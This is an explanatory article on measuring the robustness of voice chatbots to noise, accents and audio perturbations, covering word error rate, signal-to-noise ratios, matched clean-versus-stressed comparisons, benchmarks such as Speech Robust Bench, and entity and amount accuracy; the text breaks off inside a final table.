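# Measuring the Robustness of Voice Chatbots: Speech Recognition Errors, Intent Accuracy and Response Appropriateness

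## How a voice chatbot works and what a robustness test compares

A voice chatbot is a computer program that holds a spoken conversation with a person and often carries out a task for them, such as rebooking a flight or ordering a delivery. Companies use voice chatbots mainly on customer service lines. A voice chatbot is robust if it still does the right thing when the audio is hard to process because of noise from a busy café, an accent the system handles badly, a bad connection or deliberate tampering. Testers can measure robustness numerically at several points in the system.

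*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the choice of measurement point matters. A user says "please send a package to fifteen Oak Street", but noise obscures the number and the assistant mistakes it for "fifty". If the assistant places the order at once, the package goes to the wrong house. If it asks for the number again, the package probably arrives, but the user has to answer an extra question.

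### The request in a cascade system

In a cascade system, separate programs handle the request one after another. The first, speech recognition, turns the sound into text. A tester who knows what the user said can compare that text with the user's words, usually by calculating a word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If the only error in an eight-word request is "fifty" for "fifteen", the rate is one in eight.

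A language model then reads the transcript. It has to identify the intent, which is what the user wants done (arrange a delivery), and the slots, which are the details needed to do it (number 15, Oak Street). The model also writes a tool call, which is a structured command to another program, here the order system. A tester can check the intent, the slots, and whether the tool call contains the right command and values, and can then look in the order database for exactly one order to the right address. The tester can also judge whether the model's written reply suits the user's request.

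Finally, speech synthesis reads the reply aloud, which can also introduce errors. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) compared the spoken audio with the intended text and found that most faults in the audio were garbled names, codes and similar items. A caller who hears a wrong confirmation code has no way to notice the error.

These intermediate outputs make a cascade easy to debug, which *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the practical reasons for choosing one. When an order for 15 Oak Street goes to number 50, speech recognition failed if the transcript contains "fifty", and the language model failed if it contains "fifteen". However, the language model never receives the sound. Unless the recogniser also passes on some measure of its confidence, the text "fifty Oak Street" doesn't show that the number was barely audible.

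### Speech-to-speech and hybrid systems

In a speech-to-speech system, one model takes in audio and produces audio. It still writes its tool calls as text, so a tester can inspect the order and the database, and can transcribe the spoken reply afterwards. But the model receives no transcript of the user's speech, so the tester cannot calculate a word error rate for the words it acted on.

Developers may not notice the loss, because many of them still see a transcript on their screens. OpenAI's documentation says that a separate recogniser produces this text for its speech-to-speech models, and that the text may differ from the model's own interpretation. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript reads "I had otoo accident" but the model correctly replies about an auto accident. A word error rate computed from that transcript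 would include an error the model didn't make. Presumably the transcript can also be right when the model is wrong, for example if a customer says "fifteen" and the log shows "fifteen", but the model orders 50.

A hybrid system combines a model that takes in audio and writes text with a separate speech synthesiser. As in a cascade, the reply exists as text before it is spoken. But the model processes the user's speech directly, as a speech-to-speech system does, so there is no intermediate transcript to check for recognition errors.

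This difference affects how evaluators assign blame for errors. Bogavelli and colleagues judge the language model in a cascade against the transcript it received, and judge the other two types against what the user meant to say, because those models must also interpret the audio. The rule is sensible, but it can score the same mistake differently. If a cascade's language model receives "fifty" because of a transcription error and orders for number 50, it counts as faithful to its input, while a speech-to-speech model that places the same order does not. The state of the order database is therefore a safer measure for comparing whole systems.

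At least one audio model contains something like a hidden transcript, but testers could recover only parts of it to score. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) examined models that take in speech and write text, the kind that hybrids contain. In one of them, Ultravox, words from the spoken sentence became readable in the later layers of the network, though only about a third of the decoded text fragments matched the true transcript. Removing the directions in the model's internal states that carried text reduced its accuracy at sorting spoken news items by topic from 82.9% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 78.9%. This shows that the model depends on something like text, but reading that text requires access to the model's internals, which the commercial systems do not give.

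### Natural stress and how loud it is

Natural stress is any change to the sound caused by everyday conditions. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) simulates phone calls with varied accents, street and indoor noise, barking dogs, muffled speech as the caller moves away from the microphone, and asides such as "hold on" to someone else in the room. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) also includes room echo, competing speakers and gaps in the signal.

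Papers can use the same label for quite different changes to the audio. To imitate packet loss, the dropping of small pieces of audio on a poor connection, *Proactive for Uncertainty* compresses the sound heavily, while Ray and colleagues delete about 2% of the short audio frames. Ivry and colleagues replace the word "fifteen" with silence, which changes the task because the chatbot no longer receives the number. It should then ask for the number, and a guess counts as a fault even if it is correct.

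For added noise there is at least a common scale. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the average power of the speech with that of the added sound, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (speech power ÷ noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, the speech and the noise are equally strong. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 20 dB a hundred times. *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* illustrates these ratios with speech at a steady 65 decibels and a recording of a busy café behind it. With the café at 45 decibels, the SNR is 20 dB and listening is easy. With the café at 55 decibels, the SNR is 10 dB and listening takes some effort. The hard condition used an SNR of 4 dB because earlier field studies of older adults with hearing loss had found it typical of noisy situations.

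At 0 dB, the café noise is as loud as the person speaking. *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise* used that level because people find it difficult but manageable. In *Development and validation of a sentence-in-noise test for signal-to-noise ratio loss*, listeners with normal hearing recognized half of the keywords at about −1 dB. So when a chatbot fails at 0 dB, it fails at a level where people also miss many words. A chatbot that performs well between 5 and 20 dB, the range that Laskar and colleagues tested, has not yet been tested at the harder noise levels.

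Steady hiss and a crowd of voices can have the same SNR but affect recognition very differently. The SNR is also usually averaged over the whole recording, while voices tend to get quieter towards the end of a sentence. For that reason, *Mishearing as a Side Effect* set its levels by the final word, which was the one it was testing. In the delivery request, "Oak Street" may well have a lower SNR than the nominal one.

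### Attacks

In an attack, someone chooses the sound to make the system fail. An attacker might compute a faint signal that, when added to the recording, makes the recogniser output "fifty" although a human listener still clearly hears "fifteen". *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) formally defines the difference for image classifiers, but the definitions also apply to voice chatbots. Let f be the system, x the input and y the correct answer.

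Average case: the mean, over distortions c, of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Worst case: the minimum, over changes δ smaller than b, of P( f(x + δ) = y )

A system's average accuracy depends on how often each distortion occurs. If a system handles 90% of requests correctly in quiet and 70% in café noise, its average is 88% when one call in ten comes from a café and the rest come from quiet places. The average falls to 80% when half the calls come from cafés. An average is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of conditions.

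Calculating the worst case doesn't require these frequencies, because the attacker picks the condition, but the attacker's changes to the recording must stay within a limit b, called the perturbation budget. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the whole recording with a different request, and every system would score zero.

Robustness to random noise and robustness to deliberate attack have to be measured separately. A thousand random samples of café noise will almost certainly miss the signal an attacker would compute, and a successful attack doesn't show how many callers in cafés get their packages.

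### Clean and stressed copies of the same request

Testers use a matched comparison, in which the same system, with the same settings, attempts the same task on clean input and on stressed input. Without the clean run, they couldn't tell whether noise caused the failures, since a chatbot that fails on 40% of noisy calls might fail on 40% of quiet ones too. Ivry and colleagues start a fresh conversation for each version of the input and fix how the simulated user will respond if the system asks something, so that only the audio differs.

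"Clean" here means without the added stress, not necessarily perfect. The clean calls in *τ-Voice*, for example, already have telephone-quality sound. Laskar and colleagues add a typed version of every request, which shows what the model can do without speech input. Some stressed recordings are hard to match exactly with clean ones. A tester can add noise to an existing recording, but an accent normally requires another voice. Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge that their French-accent condition changes the speaker as well as the accent.

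A matched comparison yields three numbers. The score under stress is simply the share of stressed requests that the system handles correctly. The other two are:

Drop = clean score − stressed score, in percentage points

Relative drop = drop ÷ clean score

Here are two hypothetical systems.

| System | Clean score | Stressed score | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 22% |
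| B | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 8% |

A is the better choice for a noisy place because it gets 70 out of a hundred noisy requests right, while B gets 55. B's maker could still truthfully advertise it as the more noise-resistant product, because its drop is much smaller by either calculation.

A system can have a smaller drop than another and still complete fewer tasks. In the tests by Ray and colleagues, Google's voice model had the smallest drop of three, from 31% of tasks completed to 26%. xAI's fell from 51% to 38% but was still well ahead. The drop is misleading when the clean score is very low, because a system that starts at 1% can lose at most one point, yet losing it is a relative drop of 100%.

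Still, the drop is useful because it indicates what to repair. Of B's 45 failures per hundred noisy requests, about 40 would also occur in silence, so better noise removal could raise B's score by perhaps five points, compared with up to twenty for A.

A large drop in accuracy sometimes reverses the ranking, so the system that scores best on clean audio may not be the best choice for a noisy room. Billa tested how well systems could classify spoken sentences as expressing a positive or negative opinion. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 90.4% on clean audio, two points ahead of a cascade that used OpenAI's Whisper for speech recognition. With a babble of voices added at 0 dB, Gemini fell to 80.2%, and the cascade led by 5.6 points.

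Cascades may not resist noise better in general, since Bogavelli and colleagues found roughly the opposite. When they combined a French accent with coffee shop noise, task completion fell by an average of 19 points in their cascades and by at most 5 in their speech-to-speech systems. The two studies used different models, and the tasks may also explain part of the conflict. A sentence often keeps its positive tone when a word or two is wrong, but a flight change fails if one character of the booking code is wrong. Nobody has separated the effects of the models and the tasks, so for now the type of system does not reliably predict its robustness.

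Robustness tests also differ in how much of the system they cover. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tests speech recognition in 114 difficult scenarios, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot then identifies the user's intent or responds appropriately.

### How much of a drop is chance

Ivry and colleagues illustrate their scoring with ten invented recordings, on which success falls from nine out of ten to six. Ten recordings are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for this large drop. Even if three successes became failures under stress and no failure became a success, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, as often as three coin tosses all match.

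Some requests are harder than others, and matching removes that difference by comparing results within each pair. The measured drop depends on how many requests change their result, and in which direction. If 22 out of 100 requests to system A go from success to failure under noise and 2 go the other way, the drop is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true drops reasonably compatible with the data) of about 11 to 29. If system B loses 10 and gains 5, its drop is 5 points with an interval of about −3 to 13, so noise may not be hurting B at all.

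Ray et al. and Bogavelli et al. both use paired permutation tests. These tests randomly swap the "clean" and "stressed" labels within pairs many thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one.

A test also needs repeated runs, because the same chatbot can handle the same recording differently from one run to the next. For scores that a program can check exactly, such as those based on the final state of a database, Bogavelli and colleagues traced between 53% and 100% of the variation to differences between repeated runs of the same scenario. With only one clean run and one stressed run of the delivery request, a wrong address in the stressed run could come from the noise or from this variation between runs.

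## Word error rate and its change under stress

Speech recognition is the first step at which the delivery request can go wrong, and testers nearly always measure it by word error rate (WER). They write down what the user actually said, which gives the reference transcript, and count how many words they would have to change to get from there to the recogniser's text:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference.

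### Counting the errors

One missing or extra word shifts every word after it, so the error count depends on how the two texts are aligned. Suppose the recogniser turns "please send a package to fifteen Oak Street" into "um please send package to fifteen Oak Street". Both have eight words. Comparing them position by position gives three errors, because "um" lines up with "please", "please" with "send", and "send" with "a". WER uses the smallest possible count, called the minimum edit distance, which here is two, one for the added "um" and one for the missing "a".

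A program finds it by filling in a grid. Each cell holds the fewest edits that turn the reference words down to that row into the transcript words up to that column. This is the grid for the first four words of each text:

| Reference ↓ / Transcript → | (start) | um | please | send | package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| please | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| send | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
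| a | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| package | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each new cell takes the lowest of three values: the cell above plus one (a deletion), the cell to the left plus one (an insertion), or the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus one only if the two words differ (a substitution). The bottom right cell holds the answer. The remaining four words match, so they add nothing to it.

With the same method, a tester can score this transcript against the one from the noisy café:

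| Transcript | S | D | I | WER | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| please send a package to fifty Oak Street | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | wrong |
| um please send package to fifteen Oak Street | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% | right |

The transcript that sends the package to the wrong house has half the error rate of the one that sends it to the right house, because the formula is designed to count every word equally, whether it is "fifteen" or "a". The next section covers measures that avoid this problem by counting only the words that matter.

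WER can also exceed 100%, because insertions, unlike deletions and substitutions, are not limited by N. If a user answers "yes" and the recogniser writes "yes I would like that", the four added words give a WER of 400%. Therefore, 100 minus the WER is not the percentage of words the recogniser got right.

A very high word error rate on one subset can distort an average. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a benchmark of African-accented English, one of Nvidia's Parakeet recognisers had word error rates of about 35% and 24% on two robustness subsets and 212% on a third. Its mean of 90% is not close to any of the three results.

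Very high values are also hard to interpret. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested versions of OpenAI's Whisper on Javanese speech with added noise. One version had a WER of 149% at an SNR of −10 dB, but this fell to 122% at −20 dB, where the noise has a hundred times the power of the speech. Presumably the model wrote fewer words at the higher noise level. Once WER reaches around 100%, it measures how much text the recogniser produces rather than how much of the speech got through.

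### Choices behind the number

Two testers can compute different WERs from the same audio and recogniser. The usual cause is text normalisation, the clean-up of both transcripts before the comparison. Suppose the recogniser writes "Please send a package to 15 Oak St." A strict comparison finds three errors (the capital letter, the digits and the abbreviation), or 37.5%, even though a courier could use the transcript. Removing punctuation and capitals, as Shah and colleagues do in *Speech Robust Bench*, leaves two errors, or 25%. A normaliser that also converts numbers and abbreviations leaves none.

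Normalisation fails worst when the reference and recogniser transcripts use different scripts. *REMORA* (2026) evaluated a spoken memory assistant partly on speech that mixes Hindi and English. The reference transcripts were in Devanagari and the recogniser wrote in Latin script, so correctly recognised words counted as errors. The paper reports the resulting WER only as an upper bound.

Error rates also depend on how a developer runs the recogniser. Casablanca's *Why Your ASR Benchmark Isn't Telling You the Whole Truth*, a company's research post and so fairly weak evidence, reports differences of more than six percentage points between providers running the same model. Recognisers built on language models also need a written instruction, and its wording can change the error rate. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten paraphrases of the same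 request to transcribe. The standard deviation of the error rate was at most 0.6 points in English but 46 points on Chinese children's speech.

The WER for a set of recordings depends on how their errors are combined. Suppose the recogniser makes one error in the eight-word request and then writes "yeah" when the user confirms with "yes". Pooling divides all the errors by all the words, giving two in nine, or 22%. Averaging the two recordings' separate rates (12.5% and 100%) gives 56%. Most papers pool, which makes sense for dictation. For a chatbot, pooling can hide failures on short replies, which are often the ones that confirm an order. Tay and colleagues found English WERs of 39% to 74% on recordings of fewer than six words.

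The same choice arises when a benchmark combines several datasets, and it can change which recogniser ranks first. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 recognisers on four sets of English recordings. It pooled results within each set, then took a plain mean of the four so that the largest set would not dominate. ElevenLabs' Scribe came first at 6.72%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had 7.43%. But Qwen3 did better on the set of conversations, which holds 15.4 hours of audio, while the other three sets hold about two and a half hours together. Weighting by hours of audio gives roughly 6.6% for Qwen3 and 7.2% for Scribe. Neither weighting is wrong, but a buyer whose customers mostly chat should probably prefer weighting by hours.

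An average WER also hides the worst cases. Tay and colleagues made a room's echo gradually stronger and plotted one recogniser's overall WER alongside its 90th-percentile WER, which one recording in ten exceeds. The overall WER grew gradually, while the 90th percentile rose faster. They suggest treating the "elbow", where the 90th-percentile curve begins to climb steeply, as the limit of safe use. This seems right for a voice chatbot, since callers are affected by errors in their own requests rather than by the average.

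For languages such as Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, testers use character error rate (CER), the same formula applied to characters. CER gives partial credit for near misses, which can understate errors that change the meaning. Writing "fifty" for "fifteen" takes three character edits out of 43 (counting spaces), or 7%, while the harmless transcript with "um" takes five, or 12%. CER therefore rates the harmless transcript as worse, as WER does.

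Finally, the reference transcript may be wrong. Ayllon and colleagues found incorrect transcripts in VoxPopuli, a widely used set of recordings from the European Parliament, by having people check places where a panel of recognisers disagreed with the reference. Some recognisers reproduced the incorrect reference even though the audio contradicted it, which gives them a lower WER than a recogniser that writes what the speaker said. This behaviour largely disappeared when a generic synthetic voice read the correct sentence, which suggests that the recognisers had memorised something about the original recordings.

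Memorisation complicates robustness tests because many of them add noise to public recordings that a recogniser may have memorised. If it has partly memorised the clean version, its clean WER is too low. It then looks less robust than it is if the noise stops it from recalling the recording, and more robust than it is if it can still recall it. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) therefore repeats its memorisation tests on noisy copies. In one of these tests, the tester silences a number in the recording and checks whether the recogniser writes it anyway. The noise is at 10 dB, which has little effect on overall WER, so any change in the test results is unlikely to come from a general failure to transcribe.

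### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* attempted to combine all the common kinds of stress in one test of speech recognition. Its 114 scenarios start from clean recordings of audiobooks and TED talks in English, Spanish and other languages. Shah and colleagues add street and household noise, echo, the acoustics of real and simulated rooms, white noise, filters, and effects such as changed pitch and speed. For conditions that are hard to simulate, they use real recordings of accented speech, dinner parties and meetings, the last two with microphones both near the speakers and across the room. They also include two kinds of attack, one that computes a separate disturbance for each recording and one that looks for a single disturbance that works on all of them.

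The main text gives the SNRs of the added noise as 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, but a table in the preprint's appendix lists 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB. If the lowest SNR was 10 dB, the benchmark left out the hardest conditions.

The basic measure of robustness is WER degradation:

WER degradation = stressed WER − clean WER

The change in WER is the drop with its sign reversed, because a higher WER is worse. The comparison is matched for added noise, but not for accents, dinner parties or meetings. For those, the benchmark subtracts the WER on audiobooks from the WER on quite different speech, so the result also includes the effect of the type of speech, such as reading aloud versus conversation.

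A plain average of the degradation over all scenarios would mostly reflect the harshest ones. So Shah and colleagues divide by an estimate of how much each scenario damages the sound:

Normalised WER degradation = WER degradation ÷ estimated loss of speech quality

The estimate comes from two programs that predict a mean opinion score, the average rating that human listeners would give a recording. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) uses signal processing to compare the damaged recording with the clean original. DNSMOS, a neural network developed for testing noise suppression, rates the damaged recording without the original. The benchmark reverses the sign of the scores, so higher means more damage, and rescales them to an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 25.

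In the appendix, music at 30 dB has a damage score of 22 and music at 0 dB has a score of 79, so ten extra points of WER count about three and a half times as much under the faint music as under the loud music. Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, reason that fairly clean speech is common and badly distorted speech is rare, so a recogniser shouldn't give up accuracy on fairly clean speech to gain it on badly distorted speech.

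That preference is sensible, but it is a choice, and it can change the result. Shah and Raj trained recognisers that differed only in their numerical representation of sound. In one comparison on audiobooks, the representation with the lower plain degradation (16.9 points against 17.4) had the slightly worse normalised score.

The estimate of damage is also less reliable than its formula suggests. For a recording played at seven-eighths of its normal speed, DNSMOS gives a damage score of 18, while PESQ gives 86, about what it gives for white noise as strong as the speech. Presumably PESQ treats the changed timing as damage. Averaging the two scores makes slightly slow speech almost as "difficult" as another person talking at 10 dB, so errors on it count for less than they should. Both programs predict how good speech sounds, not how easy the words are to make out.

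For attacks, Shah and colleagues report only the plain degradation, without dividing it by the loss of audio quality. An attacker computes the disturbance for a particular recogniser, so each recogniser receives different audio with a different quality score. If attacks raised the WER of two recognisers by 40 points each, but the disturbance for the first sounded harsher, dividing by the loss of quality would make the first look more robust even though the attacks did equal harm. Café noise doesn't cause this problem because every recogniser receives the same noise. These WER figures compare the output with the words the user spoke. Researchers who study attacks also compute WER against the phrase the attacker wanted, where a low value means the attack worked.

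The English results are from 2024. The table shows six of the recognisers: two of OpenAI's Whisper models, Nvidia's Parakeet and Canary, and the older HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

| Recogniser | Clean WER | Normalised degradation, without attacks | WER degradation, attack on each recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 | 53.6 points |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 15.0 | 69.1 points |
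| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 15.4 | 56.6 points |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 17.5 | 61.7 points |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 33.5 | 36.8 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 31.1 points |

Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers, at the time but came fifth for robustness here, while Whisper large-v2, tenth on that leaderboard, came first. Canary fell behind because it was much more sensitive than the Whisper models to echo, real rooms, and changes of speed and pitch. The order almost reverses under attack, where wav2vec, the worst of the six on ordinary distortion, lost the least accuracy.

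Added noise already had little effect on the best recognisers. Whisper large-v2 had a normalised degradation of 3 for environmental noise, compared with 41 for speech recorded by distant microphones at dinner parties and meetings.

### Newer recognisers under similar stress

Nvidia's own evaluation of two newer models, *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), is the closest match to the benchmark's noise test. It uses the same audiobook recordings, with music and noise from one of the same collections. Parakeet's WER was 1.92% with practically no noise, 2.15% at 10 dB, 4.82% at 0 dB and 12.21% at −5 dB. At the same levels, Canary's was 2.18%, 2.29%, 5.08% and 19.38%. Canary's lowest WER was 2.01%, at 25 dB, perhaps because much of its training audio contained some noise.

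Between clean speech and 10 dB, the word error rate of these recognisers rises by about a fifth of a percentage point or less. A test of read English that stops at 10 dB therefore no longer distinguishes between good recognisers.

WER still depends heavily on the type of noise. *Oído* (2026) describes a recogniser small enough to run on a five-dollar chip. At an SNR of 5 dB, car noise raised its WER by less than 0.3 points, and kitchen or living-room noise raised it by one to two points. Cafeteria noise at the same SNR, which contains other people's voices, raised it by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Background voices are harder to filter out than engine noise because they consist of the same sounds as the customer's speech.

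Recent recognisers also struggle when several kinds of stress combine, as they do in real calls. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested speech recognition for financial voice assistants with British speakers. The average WER was 6.0% on clean audio, 9.8% with echo, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line and 20.0% with overlapping speech. When several degradations were combined, it rose to 28.6%, which is 22.6 points higher than on clean audio.

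Results on read speech also don't carry over to conversation. Tay and colleagues applied the same changes to both kinds of recording and averaged the English WER over seven recognisers, including Gemini 3 Pro and Whisper large-v3:

| Change to the audio | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Landline telephone | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
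| Clipping (distortion from overload) | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Bursts of noise between phrases | 6.7% | 87.6% |

The last row is strange because the bursts last less than half a second and leave every spoken word intact, yet they raise the word error rate by nearly 68 points on conversation, compared with 2.5 points on read sentences. Many of the added errors are probably insertions, where the recognisers produced text for stretches with no speech. People who transcribed samples from the benchmark had an average error rate of 4.7%, so the audio as a whole is intelligible to humans.

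The mix of error types affects what a chatbot can do about them. In the *REMORA* tests, noise raised WER almost entirely through substitutions. In the delivery request, a substituted number is harder to detect than a missing one. A chatbot that receives "send a package to Oak Street" can recognize that the number is missing and ask for it, whereas "fifty Oak Street" looks complete.

### Speakers and sounds that an average hides

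A voice chatbot can have a low average WER and still serve some callers very poorly. If 90% of a company's callers have a WER of 5% and the other 10% have a WER of 20%, the average is 6.5%, and a reader can't tell from that figure that the second group exists.

Ayllon and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume collected recordings to break down the average WER. Their accent set has ten clips for each of 23 accents. The ten best recognisers had WERs of 4.4% to 7.0% on native English and 6.6% to 13.0% on English from places where it is widely used as a second language, such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines. The gap between native and non-native speakers was 2.2 points for Scribe and 8.0 points for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. Comparing standard American with all other accents would have obscured this gap, because the second group includes both British speakers and people who learned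 English later.

Each of the ten best recognisers had a higher WER on happy, excited or laughing speech than on angry or frightened speech, by 3.3 to 5.1 points. Scribe's WER, for example, was 7.8% on the first kind and 4.2% on the second. The suggested explanation is that training data contain little joyful speech and that laughter changes pronunciation more than anger does. This is plausible but was not tested here.

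The ten best recognisers had WERs of 2.6% to 4.0% with background music and 12.5% to 19.5% with background noise such as crowds, traffic and restaurants. Another recogniser, CrisperWhisper, had a WER of 7% with music and 57% with noise. A single "background audio" score combining music and noise would not accurately describe performance in either condition.

These comparisons are not matched, because the clips come from online videos and the groups also differ in topic and recording quality. There are also only ten clips per accent. Other data show how much this can matter. In *PAREDA* (2026), a set of recorded discussions about language research, OpenAI's Whisper service had a WER of about 18% for Australian speakers and 10% for Indian speakers, the opposite of the usual pattern. When the testers sped the recordings up by half, the rates rose to 26% and 15%. Which group the speed affected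 more depends on the measure, since WER rose more for the Australian speakers in percentage points (eight against five) but slightly more for the Indian speakers in relative terms (50% against 44%).

Shah and colleagues compared women and men using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of women's WER to men's. Zero means equal rates, and 1 means the WER is twice as high for women. On average, the recognisers did worse for women on English and Spanish audiobooks and worse for men on TED talks, meetings and crowdsourced recordings, so the choice of recordings probably explains these differences more than the recognisers do.

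The gap for children is too large for this explanation. Tay and colleagues found that the best of their seven recognisers had a WER of 18.2% on English-speaking children, while all seven were below 3% on speakers aged fifty and over. When a speech synthesiser read the children's sentences in a childlike voice, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 3.7%, compared with 21.7% on the real children. The synthetic voices had a childlike pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation, so a test that relies on synthetic callers can miss most of the errors that occur with real children.

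### Whether a low clean WER is enough

Across the recognisers in *Speech Robust Bench*, those with lower clean WERs tended to degrade less, and larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones. This supports the idea that a recogniser that has learned speech well should cope better in all conditions. Since clean WER is also easy to measure, a developer might reasonably ask whether stress testing is necessary.

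But a tendency across all recognisers, including some very weak ones, doesn't help much in choosing between good ones. In the audiobook part of the benchmark, a version of wav2vec 2.0 had a clean WER of 1.8%, less than half of Whisper large-v2's 3.9%, but its normalised degradation was 12.6 against Whisper's 3.5. Shah and colleagues found that the link between clean WER and robustness was much weaker for attacks.

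Later results, including the reversed ranking that Billa found in loud babble, are consistent with this. In tests by Tay and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's WER averaged 3.8% across languages on clean read speech and 61.2% on conversation with bursts of noise.

Effective robustness measures the part of a recogniser's stressed WER that its clean WER does not predict. To calculate it, researchers plot stressed WER against clean WER for many recognisers, fit a line, and measure how far each recogniser falls from it. *Whisper-LM* (2025) adapts this measure from image recognition to speech. Whisper and wav2vec clearly fall on different lines, so clean WER alone is not enough to predict WER under stress.

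Training a model to handle noise can make it less accurate on clean speech. In *ASR Under Noise*, training one Whisper model on noisy Javanese raised its WER on clean speech from 60.4% to 65.1%. The noise-trained version was still slightly worse than the ordinary one at 10 dB (73.2% against 72.2%), but it was better at 5 dB (80.0% against 84.0%) and 0 dB (90.9% against 101.5%). Both versions are too inaccurate for a real chatbot, but the results show that choosing a model by clean WER alone can mean choosing the one that works worse for callers with loud background noise.

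## Errors in the words that matter

WER counts every word equally. Testers can correct for this by checking only the values a task depends on, by computing how much the transcript's meaning differs from the original, or by asking a language model whether the meaning is the same.

### Key entities

A key entity is a value that the system must get exactly right, such as a name, an amount, an address or a confirmation code. A tester lists the entities in each recording and checks each one against the transcript:

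Entity accuracy = entities preserved ÷ entities spoken

The delivery request has one key entity, the address. The transcript with "fifty" scores 0 out of 1, and the one that adds "um" and drops "a" scores 1 out of 1. Entity accuracy therefore ranks the two correctly, unlike WER.

Voice Code Bench, built by Besimple AI, applies this measure to 300 recordings of people reading English workplace messages. The recordings contain 1,482 annotated values, such as phone numbers and file paths. The benchmark joined the Open ASR Leaderboard in December 2026. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10% there. Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and lost 188, while Parakeet preserved 78.81% and lost 314.

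A model judge follows written rules to decide whether the transcript preserves each value. In *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026), for example, a phone number without its hyphens passes because the digits still identify it. "500 micrograms" for "500 mg" fails, and so does "dry run" for the command option "--dry-run", because the software needs the dashes.

The two recognisers' similar WERs are partly due to how the leaderboard counts errors. Baumgartner and colleagues accept either the spoken or the written form of each value, so "212-555-0100" is not an error when the speaker read out the digits. With this scoring, WER alone already favours Whisper, at 5.8% against 9.3% for Parakeet. The difference between WER and entity accuracy is clearer for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, which had the lowest WER of the 19 systems they tested (4.3%) but came twelfth on entity accuracy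 (84.5%). OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe preserved the most values (91.8%), with a WER of 5.9%.

Across the 19 systems, the rank correlation between WER and entity accuracy was −0.28, where −1 would mean that a lower WER always goes with higher entity accuracy. An earlier version of the paper, with 12 systems and a stricter WER, reported −0.73. The link may therefore be weak or fairly strong, depending on which systems testers include and how they count word errors.

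Addresses were among the hardest values to preserve. The median system preserved 55% of the 40 postal addresses, while the systems together preserved 93.7% of numbers, amounts, dates and similar values. An order usually needs several values, so Baumgartner and colleagues also report the share of recordings in which the system preserved every value. The best systems reached 68.7%. The share fell from 63.5% for recordings with three values to 41.4% for those with seven or eight, although accuracy per value stayed at about 84%.

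Voice Code Bench uses clear dictation, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy drops in harder conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) offers some evidence from dictated messages, some of them whispered or recorded with fan noise. Deepgram's recogniser got names right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words. Much of that gap came from the fan noise and whispering, and no recogniser had a clear gap on quiet English. Names made up only 183 of 10,776 words, so even Deepgram's gap added 0.2 points to its WER. Twelve other comparisons showed smaller gaps that could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that noise generally harms names more than other words.

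### Sums of money

Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, calculated a separate error rate for the values that cost their users money. Their chatbots negotiated freight prices with a simulated haulier, whose lines came from recordings in telephone quality. The formula is the one for WER, restricted to amounts:

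Error on amounts = (substituted + deleted + inserted amounts) ÷ amounts spoken

Two of the systems were cascades with the same speech recogniser, connected by the software frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The third was GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech system from OpenAI.

| System | WER | Error on amounts | Errors / amounts spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 6.03% | 13.01% | 16 / 123 |
| LiveKit | 4.93% | 12.61% | 14 / 111 |
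| GPT-Live | 1.47% | 2.86% | 4 / 140 |

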